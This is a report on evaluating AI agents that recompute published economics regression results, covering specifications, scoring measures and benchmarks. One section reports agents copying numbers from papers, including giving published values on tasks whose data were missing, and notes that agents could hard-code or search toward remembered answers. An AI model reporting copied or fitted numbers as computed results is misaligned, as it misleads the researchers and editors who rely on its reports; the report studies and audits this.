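# Measuring how well AI agents replicate published economics results: coefficients, p-values and significance levels

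## What a published regression result is and what it means to replicate one

Much of empirical economics relies on regressions, which estimate how an outcome such as earnings varies with other quantities. Journals print these estimates in tables, and leading journals now require authors to post the data and code behind them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began using this material to test AI agents, which are language models that can read files, write and run code, and revise their work. They give an agent a published paper's data, ask it to recompute a result, and compare its answer with the printed number. There are several ways to measure the match, and which of two answers is better can depend on the measure used.

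### One row of a regression table

Take an invented study of a job-training programme. Its authors have records on 2,000 people, some of whom completed the programme. They regress weekly earnings on programme completion, age and years of schooling, and print this:

| | Weekly earnings (dollars) |
|---|---|
| Completed training | 12.0\*\* |
| | (5.0) |
| Observations | 2,000 |

The coefficient is 12.0, which means that people who completed the programme earned an estimated $12 a week more than people of the same age and schooling who did not. Whether the difference can be interpreted as an effect of the programme depends on how people came to enrol.

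The figure in parentheses is the standard error. A different sample of 2,000 people from the same population would have produced a somewhat different coefficient, and the standard error of $5 estimates the typical size of that variation. The t-statistic is the coefficient divided by the standard error, 12.0 / 5.0 = 2.40, so the estimate is 2.4 standard errors from zero.

The p-value turns that distance into a probability. It is the chance of a t-statistic at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true coefficient were zero. In a sample of this size a t-statistic of 2.40 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016. (This is not the probability that the programme has no effect, although people often read it that way.)

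Stars are shorthand for the p-value. The usual convention, mentioned in economist Marc Bellemare's blog post on journal house style, is one star for a p-value below 0.10, two for below 0.05 and three for below 0.01. The training coefficient gets two stars because its p-value of 0.016 is between 0.01 and 0.05. In large samples, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a t-statistic of 1.96.

The last row gives the number of observations, which are the records used in the regression. Anyone recomputing the result can check their sample against this number. An agent that ends up with 1,870 people has dropped some who were in the published regression, and its coefficient will probably differ too.

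The specification is the exact regression that produced the row. It consists of the outcome, the explanatory variables, the sample, the estimator (the rule for computing coefficients from data) and the type of standard error. Changing any of these can change the printed numbers, but not necessarily all of them. Suppose the regression had used standard errors clustered by town, which allow for the fact that people in the same town tend to have related earnings. The coefficient would still be 12.0, but the standard error might be 6.5.

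Real tables seldom contain all of these statistics. The American Economic Review's *Style Guide* bans asterisks for significance and requires standard errors in parentheses, so readers must work out the p-values themselves. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, extracted the tables of 48 economics and political science papers and found 5,149 coefficients and 4,253 standard errors, but only 779 p-values and 10 t-statistics. Anyone scoring an agent's p-value will therefore often have to derive the original p-value from the published coefficient and standard error.

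### Kinds of replication

Economists have used "replication" for several different exercises. *A framework for evaluating reproducibility and replicability in economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2025) uses "reproducibility" only for tests on the same data as the original study and "replicability" only for tests on new data, and divides the two into five types in total.

Computational reproducibility is the narrowest form of replication. The tester runs the authors' posted code on their posted data and checks whether it produces the published results, which are 12.0 and 5.0 in the training example. This can fail because software goes out of date and posted files are sometimes incomplete. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Computational Reproducibility in Finance* reports an exact match for only 52 percent of more than 1,000 tests.

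Dreber and Johannesson coined the name "recreate reproducibility" for the next type. The tester has the paper and access to the same data or data source, but lacks the original analysis code, the exact data set it was run on, or both. Most of the work is rebuilding the analysis from its description, which often leaves out details that the code would settle. The training paper may say that it controlled for age without saying whether age entered as a number or as a set of age bands. It may not mention how it handled people who had no earnings. Kohler and colleagues set their agents this kind of task, giving them the original data and a description of the methods, but not the code or the results.

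*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (June 2026) tested whether two agents, Claude Code and Codex, could reproduce two tables from a 2014 social science paper. Given the original code, both matched the tables exactly. With only a description of the methods, Codex got about 1 percent of the entries exactly right and Claude Code got fewer. An entry counted as right only if its significance marker matched and its odds ratio and z-score matched to three decimals. A replication score therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the agent had the original code.

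Robustness reproducibility also uses the same data, but tests whether the result holds under other defensible analyses. The tester might add a control for region, or leave out the top 1 percent of earners. A full version, called a multiverse analysis, runs every combination of the plausible choices. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did this for 324 finance papers. For each paper, the agents first reproduced the main estimate, then built a grid of alternative specifications, estimated each one and reported how many supported the paper's claim about the direction of the effect. To keep the agents from choosing analyses based on their results, the researchers had one agent fix the grid before any agent estimated an alternative.

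The other two types need new data. A direct replication applies the original design and analysis to another sample, while a conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with a different design or analysis. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) cites a 2026 project by Muravyev that used language models to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles and re-estimate 1,005 of them on data from after the original sample period.

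A mismatch means different things for different kinds of replication. If the original code gives 11.3 instead of 12.0, there is an error in the package, the paper or the way the tester ran the code. If a rebuilt analysis gives 11.3, the agent may have made a mistake or the paper may have left out a step. But if 11.3 comes from a regression with an extra control, or from people who trained five years later, the difference isn't an error, because the estimate answers a different question. Scoring an agent by how close its estimate is to the published one therefore makes sense only for rerunning and rebuilding.

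In this report, "replication" means recomputing a published result from the same data. Stricter usage would call this "reproduction". Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, trace the looser usage in political science to a 1995 article by Gary King, who used "replication" both for re-running an existing analysis and for new studies of the same hypothesis, and they note a similar tradition in economics. They adopt the stricter terms but keep "replication package" because it is the common name. Below, "new-data replication" means testing a claim on data that the original study did not use. The reference value is the number against which a researcher scores the agent's answer, usually the one printed in the paper. A task is one result to recompute, and a run is one attempt at it.

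### What an agent does

The *InferenceNet Challenge*, a public test of AI systems on econometric tasks, divides the job into four steps. The agent reads a research specification and the source data; writes and runs code to fit the requested model; inspects the output and revises the code where needed; and returns a coefficient, a standard error and a p-value. In the training example, the agent might open the data file and find three columns that could be weekly earnings. It picks one, writes a script and gets an implausibly low average. It inspects the data and finds that missing earnings are recorded as −9. The agent removes those rows, runs the regression again and reports a coefficient of 12.0, a standard error of 5.0 and a p-value of 0.016.

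A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, known as a scaffold, runs the code, passes the output and error messages back to the model and manages the sequence of steps. *Can AI Master Econometrics?* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents an early scaffold for econometrics, built on the open-source framework MetaGPT. Its agent plans the task, writes and runs code, uses errors to correct itself, and can refine the analysis over several rounds of conversation.

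In August 2026, *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* compared chatbots that only write code with agents that can also run it, revise it and decide when to stop. Across six major models and 40 coding tasks in Stata, R and Python, the success rate rose from 84 percent with chatbots to 97 percent with agents. Letting a chatbot revise its script was enough to produce most of the gain.

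### Why economists want a score

Such work starts from the replication package, which contains the data, code and documentation that authors deposit when a paper appears. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires packages for its journals to include the programs that produce the results and the programs that turn raw data into analysis data, even when the authors cannot share the raw data. The packages for the 48 papers that Kohler and colleagues used had an average of 5,599 lines of code.

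Replication packages have also become common. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur et al. (2026) found packages for 59 percent of papers in 12 journals across the two fields in 2014, and for nearly 90 percent in 2021–2023. Checking them takes a lot of labour. The human teams in that project, who tested robustness as well as rerunning code, worked an average of 13 active days per study, though this varied widely. The AEA Data Editor's office, which checks packages before publication, handles about 400 articles a year. Undergraduates do almost all of the checks there. The office has used 201 of them so far, each with about 20 hours of training.

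*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) points out that the same automated procedure that checks one paper can be applied to hundreds or thousands. By September 2026, Schwartz and colleagues had run a language-model workflow on 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals, whereas earlier large studies had covered dozens or hundreds of articles. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices.

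A flag of this sort may mean that the paper misprints a number, the package lacks a file, or the model ran the wrong script. Before acting on thousands of flags, an editor would want to know how often the same software gets the right answer when that answer is already known. This is the practical reason to score agents, and it is why Kohler and colleagues restricted their test to papers that the Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who check published studies, had already classified as fully reproducible. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) makes a similar case about detecting errors in policy evaluation papers written by AI. Nobody can check thousands of those papers by hand, so the checking has to be automatic, and someone then has to test the checker.

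### How close is close enough

Dreber and Johannesson say the most natural indicator for rerun code is a yes or no on whether every result comes out exactly. An agent that rebuilds an analysis will often come close to the printed number without matching it, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close. Suppose two agents attempt the training result and return the following.

| | Coefficient | Standard error | t-statistic | p-value | Stars |
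|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 12.0 | 5.0 | 2.40 | 0.016 | \*\* |
| Agent A | 12.0 | 6.5 | 1.85 | 0.065 | \* |
| Agent B | 9.6 | 4.0 | 2.40 | 0.016 | \*\* |

Agent A ran the right regression but clustered the standard errors by town, which the published analysis did not do. Agent B converted earnings into an earlier year's prices, which multiplied every dollar figure by 0.8. Its coefficient and standard error shrank in the same proportion, so the t-statistic and p-value did not change.

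Xu and Yang would pass Agent A and fail Agent B, because they compare only coefficients, rounded to the number of decimals in the paper. They leave out standard errors because papers report them inconsistently and some depend on random draws. Agent A would fail and Agent B would pass under the statistical significance indicator that Dreber and Johannesson propose. It requires an effect in the same direction as the original that is also significant, typically at the 5 percent level, and Agent A's p-value is 0.065. Their other main indicator, the relative effect size, divides the new coefficient by the published one. It is 1.0 for Agent A and 0.8 for Agent B, and whether 0.8 is good enough depends on the threshold chosen. The result of any replication measure depends on which number is compared and how close the agent's answer must be to count.

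## What the agent is given: a specification, a description or the original code

Suppose three research teams each test an agent on the job-training result. The first tells the agent exactly which regression to run, the second gives it only the paper's description of its methods, and the third gives it the original code. All three agents return 12.0 and 5.0 and get full marks, even though they did very different work.

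| | Full specification | Description only | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The column `earn_wk` | "Weekly earnings" | Already in the script |
| Age | The column `age`, entered as a number | "We control for age" | Already in the script |
| Earnings recorded as −9 | Drop these rows | No mention | Already in the script |
| What is left to do | Write and run one regression | Build the sample and variables, then write and run the regression | Get an old script to run on a new machine |

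### A full specification

Chen and colleagues tested agents with full specifications in June 2025. Their prompts follow a fixed template that names the data file, method, treatment variable, outcome, controls and any special requirements. In one task, from a study of safety-belt laws and traffic deaths, the agent must estimate the effect of the column `primary` on the logarithm of the fatality rate, with no controls. It must keep only the states above the median 1982 population, add fixed effects (a separate intercept for each state and each year) and cluster the standard errors by state. It then prints the coefficient on one named term, with its standard error and p-value, in a fixed format that a program can read.

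Forty-five tasks come from published papers, most of which have Stata packages, and 18 come from a doctoral course at the University of Hong Kong and have solutions in Python. About half of the tasks use ordinary regressions. The rest use methods such as instrumental variables and regression discontinuity, which economists use to estimate causal effects.

The researchers used GPT-4o in four ways. In the first two, it wrote a script in a single attempt, in Python or Stata, and a person ran it. In the third, it worked inside Data Interpreter, a general data analysis agent that can run code and correct its errors. In the fourth, it worked inside the researchers' own agent, which adds a library of econometric functions. Each function comes with a written guide to its purpose, required inputs and options, so the model picks a function and fills in the inputs instead of writing the estimator.

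Chen and colleagues count a replication as perfect if the coefficient and standard error are each within 1 percent of their reference values and the p-value is within 0.01 of its reference value. The table gives the percentage of runs that met this standard.

| GPT-4o set-up | Coursework | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Python script, one attempt | 12.2 | 8.4 |
| Stata script, one attempt | 10.0 | 17.8 |
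| General agent | 28.9 | 14.8 |
| Agent with econometric tools | 51.9 | 27.4 |

Both agents had the same specifications and the same model, but one also had ready-made estimators for the families of methods in the test, which nearly doubled its rate of perfect replications. An agent's tools are therefore part of what it is given, along with its prompt. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and later models have long since surpassed it, so these percentages are mainly useful for comparing the four set-ups.

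The general agent did slightly worse on the papers than a single attempt at Stata code, but it got both the coefficient and the standard error within 5 percent more often, in 35.6 percent of runs compared with 22.2 percent. It probably did worse because most of the published numbers came from Stata, while the agents work in Python, where an estimator's default settings can differ slightly. A small difference is enough to miss a 1 percent limit.

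Even a full specification can have more than one reasonable reading. In one coursework task on smoking in pregnancy and birth weight, the agent has to estimate each mother's propensity score (her predicted probability of smoking) and use it in a regression. The standard solution includes only smoking and the propensity score in the final regression, which gives a coefficient of −207.7 with a standard error of 5.51. Chen and colleagues note that one may also add the controls, which gives −213.0 and 5.07. The coefficients differ by 2.5 percent and the standard errors by 7.9 percent, so an agent that added the controls would fail both the 1 percent standard and the looser one, which allows 5 percent on each.

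The trimming instruction in the same task is also ambiguous. The prompt tells the agent to trim the observations with the highest and lowest 10 percent of scores, but Chen and colleagues describe this step in their account of the solution as excluding scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. If few mothers have a predicted probability above 0.9, the two rules remove very different groups.

The amount of help in the prompt seems to matter less when a model can run its own code. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* compared prompts that stated the task alone with prompts that also included a related code example, and found that the example made more difference to chatbots than to agents.

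InferenceNet has extended the full-specification format to 1,000 Stata tasks from 286 articles in 15 business and economics journals. According to InferenceNet's *Data Card for Econometric AI Agent Testset*, each record gives the outcome, explanatory variable, controls, data source, method and special requirements. It also contains the expected answer and the article's name, so anyone running the test has to remove those fields before the agent sees the task. The project's wider collection has 2,482 tasks, which its developers also offer for training AI systems. A model trained on a task may have seen the answer, so its score on that task is weak evidence of whether it can do the work.

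The project's results page, InferenceNet's *Can AI reproduce an empirical finding?*, separates models that answer in a single pass from agents run on the DeepAgents scaffold, and lists an independent run of another system, DSH. An earlier leaderboard, CamoAiLab's *Infernet Econometrics Benchmark*, lists three things to score: whether the code runs, whether it reproduces the regression output, and whether the treatment effect has the right sign. An agent can write code that runs and get the sign right without reproducing a published number.

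### A description without the code

Kohler and colleagues took away most of this help in April 2026. Their agents could not see the papers, so a language model read each full PDF and wrote a structured description of the methods. The description covered the research question, the setting, the data sources, the steps for filtering the data and constructing variables, and, for every table, the labels, sample and regression formula. The researchers told the model to leave out numerical results and conclusions, and they checked the table descriptions for digits.

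Another model, GPT-5-mini, copied the numbers in the paper's tables into a structured file to serve as the reference values. A second copy, with every number and star deleted, became the form the agent had to fill in. For the training study, the form would have two empty rows, labelled "Completed training" and "Observations". The agent would know which regression belonged there but would not see the sample size of 2,000 people.

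The researchers checked the copying by hand on 24 tables from five papers. They found no errors in upright tables, but occasional errors in the second or third decimal place in tables that were printed sideways or ran over several pages. An agent can lose marks for a correct answer because of such an error.

The agents also received the data in the least processed form available, so they had to do much of the cleaning themselves. They wrote one Python script per table, although none of the original analyses was in Python and more than half were in Stata. Of the 48 papers, 29 are in economics: nine from the *Economic Journal*, eight from the *American Economic Review*, nine from the *American Economic Journals*, two from the *Review of Economic Studies* and one from the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. The other 19 are in political science.

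Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and scaffold, using GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5. With the best combination, GPT-5.4 on the open-source scaffold OpenCode, over 80 percent of the coefficients the agent produced were within 1.96 published standard errors of the original.

One weakness of this design is that the agent works from a language model's summary of the paper and cannot recover details the summary leaves out. Kohler and colleagues traced some failures to the summary. To test how much its form matters, they replaced it with a looser free-form description for ten papers and two agents. Paper grades, on a scale from A to F, fell by about a third of a grade on average. That drop is within the spread they found when they reran the same task, so the form of the summary may not matter much, though they tried only one alternative.

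### The original code

Other tests give the agent everything except the answer. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, June 2026) introduced SocSci-Repro-Bench, which has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, but none from economics. The agent gets the data, the code and instructions on which scripts to run and which to skip.

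The agent has to produce an estimate, such as a standardised coefficient to three decimals, in only 89 of the tasks. In another 87 it has to interpret a plot, for example by naming the measure with the highest coefficient. Another 29 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether an effect is significant at the 5 percent level, and six are about simple features of a plot, such as an axis label. For the last ten, the data are not available and the correct answer is "No Data". The percentage of tasks an agent gets right on this benchmark therefore combines reproduced coefficients with these other kinds of answers.

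Before testing any agent, the researchers ran every package by hand three times and kept only the results that matched the published ones each time. They dropped one task because the three runs gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. This selection makes it fair to blame the agent for a wrong answer, but it also removes the troublesome packages that a journal would most want help with. The researchers acknowledge that their scores probably overstate how well agents would do in practice.

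Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 percent of the tasks right on average over three runs. Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1 percent. Much of the difference came from whether the agent could get the code to run. The scripts often required missing software packages or pointed to folders that existed only on the author's computer. Claude Code fixed all of these problems, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8 percent of tasks.

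Codex's score also depended on extra instructions. With the prompt that Claude Code received, Codex got only 47.2 percent of tasks right. The researchers then added guidance on file paths and missing software, which raised the score by about 15 percentage points to 62.1 percent, with no change to the model, the data or the code.

Kohler and colleagues also tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6, as one of seven agents. None of the seven earned an A, the grade for numbers within 2 percent of the original, on more than about a quarter of the tables. The two studies used different papers and different measures, so comparing this result with 93.4 percent gives only a rough idea of how much having the original code helps.

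### Copying and memory

A replication score is valid only if the agent computed its answer. Leakage means that the agent instead found the answer in the paper, on the web or in its training data.

In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system, agents that could see the published results often copied them, so the researchers blanked the tables and prohibited agents from opening files outside their workspace or fetching the paper online. The researchers also ran two audits because the paper and its package were still on the same machine.

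One audit looked for forbidden sources. A program scanned the file paths and web addresses that each agent had accessed, and GPT-5.4-mini rated each run from clean to severe violation. The researchers inspected suspicious runs themselves and repeated any in which they found leakage. The other audit looked for results that an agent had typed in as plain numbers. In the training example, a script would fail this audit if it contained the line `coefficient = 12.0` instead of calculating 12.0 from the data.

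Giving agents the paper can lead them to copy its results. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the paper's PDF to the package in SocSci-Repro-Bench, overall accuracy rose slightly, from 93.4 to 94.5 percent for Claude Code and from 62.1 to 65.4 percent for Codex. This rise hid a drop on the ten tasks without data, where accuracy fell from 100 percent to 63.3 percent for Claude Code and to 90 percent for Codex. The agents tended to take the number from the paper instead of reporting that the data were missing. Each task was run three times, so Claude Code gave 11 wrong answers out of 30.

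The researchers also tried a prompt that told the agents to choose the results closest to those in the paper. On the tasks without data, Codex's accuracy dropped to 60 percent. Claude Code's was 70 percent, no worse than with the PDF alone.

Memorization is harder to detect. An agent whose training data included the paper might remember the 12.0 and try different specifications until one produced it. Its script would contain a real calculation and pass both audits. Researchers therefore compare agents' results on papers published before and after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end.

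Kohler and colleagues tested for leakage by comparing agents' results on ten papers from the *Economic Journal*, five from before August 2025 and five from after. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups of papers for either agent. If anything, results were slightly better on the later papers. This is only slightly reassuring, because a test with five papers on each side can detect only a large difference. Economics papers also often circulate as working papers for years before a journal publishes them, so the models may have seen the later ones too. Kohler and colleagues add that the test cannot rule out leakage from post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training on text.

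They also argue that an agent would find it hard to exploit memorised results, because it would have to turn them into working code, usually in a different language from the original. This is a good reason to doubt that agents reproduce whole analyses from memory, but it is less convincing when an agent only needs to recognise which of several specifications gives the number it remembers.

Alizadeh and colleagues also compared papers from before and after each agent's training cutoff. Claude Code got 93.3 percent of tasks right for the earlier papers and 96.2 percent for the later ones, and Codex got 62.9 and 62.5 percent. They put the cutoff at April 2025 for Claude Code and May 2024 for Codex, but Kohler and colleagues give August 2025 for both of the underlying models. If August 2025 is right, some of the later papers could have been in the training data.

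A more direct check is to ask the agent to identify the paper. Research assistants had removed titles, author names and other identifying details from the SocSci-Repro-Bench packages. Claude Code correctly named the title, authors, journal and year for six of the 54 papers (11.1 percent), and Codex did so for none. A model may still have memorised a result without being able to name its source, but widespread recall of these papers looks unlikely.

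Removing the names may matter a good deal. CORE-Bench, an older benchmark, leaves them in, and both agents scored 100 percent on its 28 social science packages. After Alizadeh and colleagues anonymised the packages, Claude Code got 88.9 percent of tasks right and Codex 76.5 percent. The researchers conclude that the original scores partly reflected retrieval of known answers. Another possible explanation is that editing names and file paths made some scripts harder to run. The share of tasks for which Codex produced no answer rose from zero to 16.7 percent.

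### One study, five amounts of information

Comparisons between benchmarks mix the effect of information with differences in papers, models and scoring. The test mentioned earlier, on two tables from a 2014 paper, avoided this by holding the study fixed. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, and its team overlaps with the one behind SocSci-Repro-Bench. The 2014 paper, by the sociologists David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, is about whether immigration undermines public support for social policy. The tables contain 72 coefficients, printed as odds ratios with stars and z-scores. An odds ratio of 1.2 means that the odds of supporting a policy are 20 percent higher when the explanatory variable is one unit higher, and a z-score is interpreted much like a t-statistic.

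Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex on GPT-5.5. The researchers gave them one of five sets of material:

- the research question
- the methods text
- the methods text and the published results
- the methods text, the published results and the authors' Stata code
- the complete package, with the article and access to the web

The stated design has ten runs per agent for each set, although one passage in the results counts five.

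Agents matched every result exactly (stars, odds ratio and z-score all correct) when given the original code, but exact matches were very rare when they had only the methods text. Adding the published results to the methods text raised Codex's average exact-match rate to 39.4 percent, while Claude Code's stayed below 1 percent.

The agents found it much easier to match only a coefficient's sign and significance stars. With the least information, Claude Code got 68.6 percent of the coefficients right by this standard and Codex 77.8 percent. Once the agents had the regression specification, both were above 91 percent. A reader could therefore conclude from the same runs that agents almost never recover a paper's findings without its code, or that they nearly always do, depending on the standard of agreement.

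Even the agents given only the research question received details that are in neither the article nor its online supplement. Alizadeh and colleagues told them which survey columns to use, how to convert the survey's codes into categories and how to match countries between the two survey waves. They also told the agents to take the immigration figures from the year before each survey. An agent working from the article alone would probably have done worse.

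The runs behind Codex's 39.4 percent varied widely. Two matched at least 95.8 percent of both the odds ratios and the z-scores, while two others matched almost none. The researchers suggest that the successful runs happened to find an equivalent of Stata's estimation routine and its rounding. But the agent also had the published table in these runs, so it could have reached the same score by copying or by trial and error.

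Codex matched 58.1 percent of the odds ratios with the specification alone and 56.9 percent when it also had the results, so seeing the results did not help with the coefficients. A z-score also depends on the standard error, and Codex may have used the printed z-scores to work out which type of standard error the paper used. In that case, it would still have calculated the z-scores, but the published results would have guided its choice of method.

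Most of the remaining errors that the researchers inspected came from choices recorded only in the original Stata script. For example, the article does not explain how to classify self-employment for people outside the labour force, how to sort the survey's education codes into three groups, or how to handle the value 999,996, which the 1996 income data use for people who gave no answer. Agents without the script had to guess, and their guesses changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents for a given outcome. A change of that size can easily alter the third decimal of an odds ratio without changing its sign or significance stars.

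## Coefficient error: percentage, exact match, sign and distance in standard errors

Studies of AI agents have used four measures of the gap between an agent's coefficient and the published one. In the definitions below, *b* is the published coefficient, *s* is its published standard error and *a* is the agent's coefficient. Vertical bars mean absolute value.

- Percentage error = 100 × |*a* − *b*| / |*b*|
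- Exact match: *a* equals *b* once *a* is rounded to as many decimals as *b* has
- Sign agreement: *a* and *b* are both positive or both negative
- Distance in standard errors = |*a* − *b*| / *s*

The table applies them to six invented answers. The first four are for the job-training result, where *b* is 12.0 and *s* is 5.0.

| Case | Published coefficient (standard error) | Agent's coefficient | Percentage error | Exact match | Same sign | Distance in standard errors |
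|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type of standard error | 12.0 (5.0) | 12.0 | 0% | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Earnings in an earlier year's prices | 12.0 (5.0) | 9.6 | 20% | No | Yes | 0.48 |
| Training variable reversed | 12.0 (5.0) | −12.0 | 200% | No | No | 4.8 |
| Cents instead of dollars | 12.0 (5.0) | 1,200.0 | 9,900% | No | Yes | 237.6 |
| Coefficient near zero | 0.001 (0.02) | 0.003 | 200% | No | Yes | 0.1 |
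| Very precise coefficient | 1.00 (0.01) | 1.03 | 3% | No | Yes | 3.0 |

An agent that chooses the wrong type of standard error gets full marks on all four measures because its coefficient is right. The other five answers fail exact match, but the remaining measures rank them very differently.

### Percentage error

Percentage error is easy to understand and works well for coefficients far from zero, but it can mislead near zero. The agent that returned 0.003 instead of 0.001 is 200 percent off, but with a standard error of 0.02, the published estimate is too imprecise to distinguish those two values from each other or from zero. The agent that returned 1.03 instead of 1.00 is only 3 percent off, yet it is outside the published 95 percent confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.02.

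The t-statistic, *t* = *b* / *s*, links percentage error to distance in standard errors:

percentage error = 100 × distance in standard errors / |*t*|

The coefficient near zero has a t-statistic of 0.05, so a gap of 0.1 standard errors is an error of 200 percent. The very precise coefficient has a t-statistic of 100, so a gap of 3 standard errors is an error of 3 percent. Any fixed percentage limit is therefore stricter for weak results than for strong ones. A limit of 10 percent allows a gap of 0.2 standard errors when *t* is 2, and a full standard error when *t* is 10.

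Rounding can also inflate the percentage error. A coefficient printed as 0.001 may have been anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015 before rounding. If the original code gave 0.0014 and the agent gets the same value, the agent appears to be 40 percent off. Kohler and colleagues avoid this by rounding the agent's numbers to the number of decimals in the paper before grading them. Percentage errors in small coefficients then come in large jumps, because the next possible answer above 0.001 is 0.002, which is 100 percent off. If the paper prints 0.000, the percentage error is undefined.

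When the original coefficient is smaller than 0.001 in absolute value, Kohler and colleagues grade the absolute difference instead of the percentage error, and give the top grade to any difference below 0.002. A printed coefficient of 0.001 is not below the cutoff, so it is still graded by percentage, and an answer of 0.003 counts as 200 percent off. The rule also ignores the standard error. If a paper prints 0.00090 with a standard error of 0.00001, an answer of 0.00190 gets the top grade even though it is more than double the original and 100 standard errors away.

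Straus and Hall (2026), in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, give an example of a small coefficient. In January 2026, Hall had Claude Code replicate a 2020 paper on voting by mail, which he co-wrote, and extend it with elections up to 2024. Straus then collected the new data independently and estimated the same regressions. For the effect on the Democratic vote share, in the specification with quadratic trends, Claude Code got 0.003 and Straus got 0.004, with a standard error of 0.003. The gap is 25 percent, but only a third of a standard error. Before rounding, it could be anything from almost nothing to 0.002. For the effect on turnout with linear trends, the estimates were 0.020 and 0.015, which are 33 percent and one standard error apart. Straus and Hall call the two sets of results nearly identical, although Claude Code had missed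 several elections. Both estimates would have failed a test with a 10 percent limit.

A single large percentage error can also distort the mean. If nine answers are exactly right and the tenth is 0.003 instead of 0.001, the mean error is 20 percent and the median is zero. Kohler and colleagues exclude errors above 300 percent from their averages because such errors often come from differences in units. That cutoff excludes an answer of 1,200 for 12.0, but it also excludes an answer of 0.005 for 0.001, which could be a trivial difference.

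Chen and colleagues deal with extreme values by counting the runs whose error is below a limit. These are their June 2025 results for tasks from published papers. All four set-ups used GPT-4o.

| | Python script, one attempt | Stata script, one attempt | General agent | Agent with econometric tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code ran | 28.89% | 38.89% | 92.59% | 93.33% |
| Coefficient within 1% | 12.44% | 18.89% | 29.63% | 46.67% |
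| Coefficient within 10% | 13.33% | 24.44% | 48.15% | 57.04% |
| Correct direction | 24.44% | 36.11% | 80.74% | 87.41% |
| Median coefficient error | 0.86% | 0.00% | 3.24% | 0.40% |
| Number of runs | 225 | 180 | 135 | 135 |

Raising the error limit from 1 to 10 percent added only about 10 percentage points to the score of the agent with econometric tools. Another 30 percent of its runs got the sign right but missed the coefficient by more than 10 percent. This agent was usually either almost exactly right or well off, as one would expect if most failures come from running a different regression and few from small numerical differences between programs. The general agent's score rose more with the looser limit, from 29.63 to 48.15 percent.

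The median errors are misleading on their own. The Stata scripts have a median error of 0.00 percent, but fewer than a fifth of them came within 1 percent of the published coefficient, so the median must leave out the runs that produced no number. This means a set-up that usually crashes can have a lower median error than one that usually produces a result.

### Exact match after rounding

Exact match needs no tolerance, but it does need a rule for deciding which computed number belongs to which cell of the published table. Xu and Yang designed such a rule for a workflow that reruns the authors' own code:

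1. A language model that can read images lists every coefficient in the paper's main regression tables.
2. The workflow runs the authors' code and records the estimates it produces.
3. The workflow rounds each estimate to the number of decimals in the printed coefficient and checks whether the two are equal.
4. It pairs printed coefficients with estimates one to one, choosing the best pairing overall, so no estimate can count twice.
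5. It calculates the share of printed coefficients that have a match. A paper is fully reproducible if all of them do, largely reproducible if more than 80 percent do, partially reproducible at 50 to 80 percent, and otherwise not reproducible.

In the training example, estimates of 11.96 and 12.04 both round to 12.0 and pass. An estimate of 11.94 rounds to 11.9 and fails, although it is only 0.5 percent off.

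How estimates are paired with printed values can change how many columns match. Suppose a table prints 0.12 in one column and 0.118 in another, and the code produces 0.1184 and 0.1231. The estimate 0.1184 rounds to 0.12 at two decimals and to 0.118 at three. If the workflow paired it with 0.12, the remaining estimate, 0.1231, would not match 0.118. The best overall pairing is 0.1184 with 0.118 and 0.1231 with 0.12, so both columns match. If the code had produced only 0.1184, just one column could match, because each estimate can be paired only once.

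The rule is stricter when the paper prints more significant digits. A printed 12.0 allows an error of about 0.4 percent either way, while a printed 0.01 allows 50 percent. A package that produces hundreds of estimates may also contain several that round to 0.01, so a match on that number is weak evidence that the code ran the right regression, much weaker than a match on 0.0137.

Xu and Yang illustrate the rule with a 2017 study of vote buying in Colombia. The workflow ran the package's 25 Stata scripts and matched 31 of the 35 coefficients in the main regression tables, or 88.6 percent. The other four needed a survey file that the package does not include because access is restricted. The paper therefore counts as only largely reproducible, even though every coefficient that the workflow could check matched.

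The rule leaves out standard errors, partly because some depend on random draws. A bootstrap standard error, for example, comes from re-estimating the regression on many random resamples of the data. Researchers can make the draws repeatable by setting a seed, a number that starts the random sequence, but the same seed may give different draws on another platform or when the computation runs on several processors.

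Xu and Yang also argue that matching the coefficient is a demanding test in itself. They point out that in a regression with instrumental variables, the coefficient depends on the instruments, controls, fixed effects, sample, weights and data transformations, so an exact match indicates that all of these are right. This is persuasive when the coefficient has several digits, but a match does not show that the type of standard error is right.

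Xu and Yang applied the rule to 384 papers from three leading political science journals, taking eight papers per journal for each year from 2010 to 2025. Of these, 109 had no replication package and another 24 had restricted data. The workflow fully reproduced 237 of the remaining 251 papers, which is 94.4 percent of those 251 and 62 percent of all 384.

Xu and Yang classify only one of the 14 shortfalls as a case in which the original code ran and gave different values from the paper. In most of the others, the package lacked data or code, or the workflow could not map its output to the printed table. In one paper, the recovered estimates were on a different scale from the published ones.

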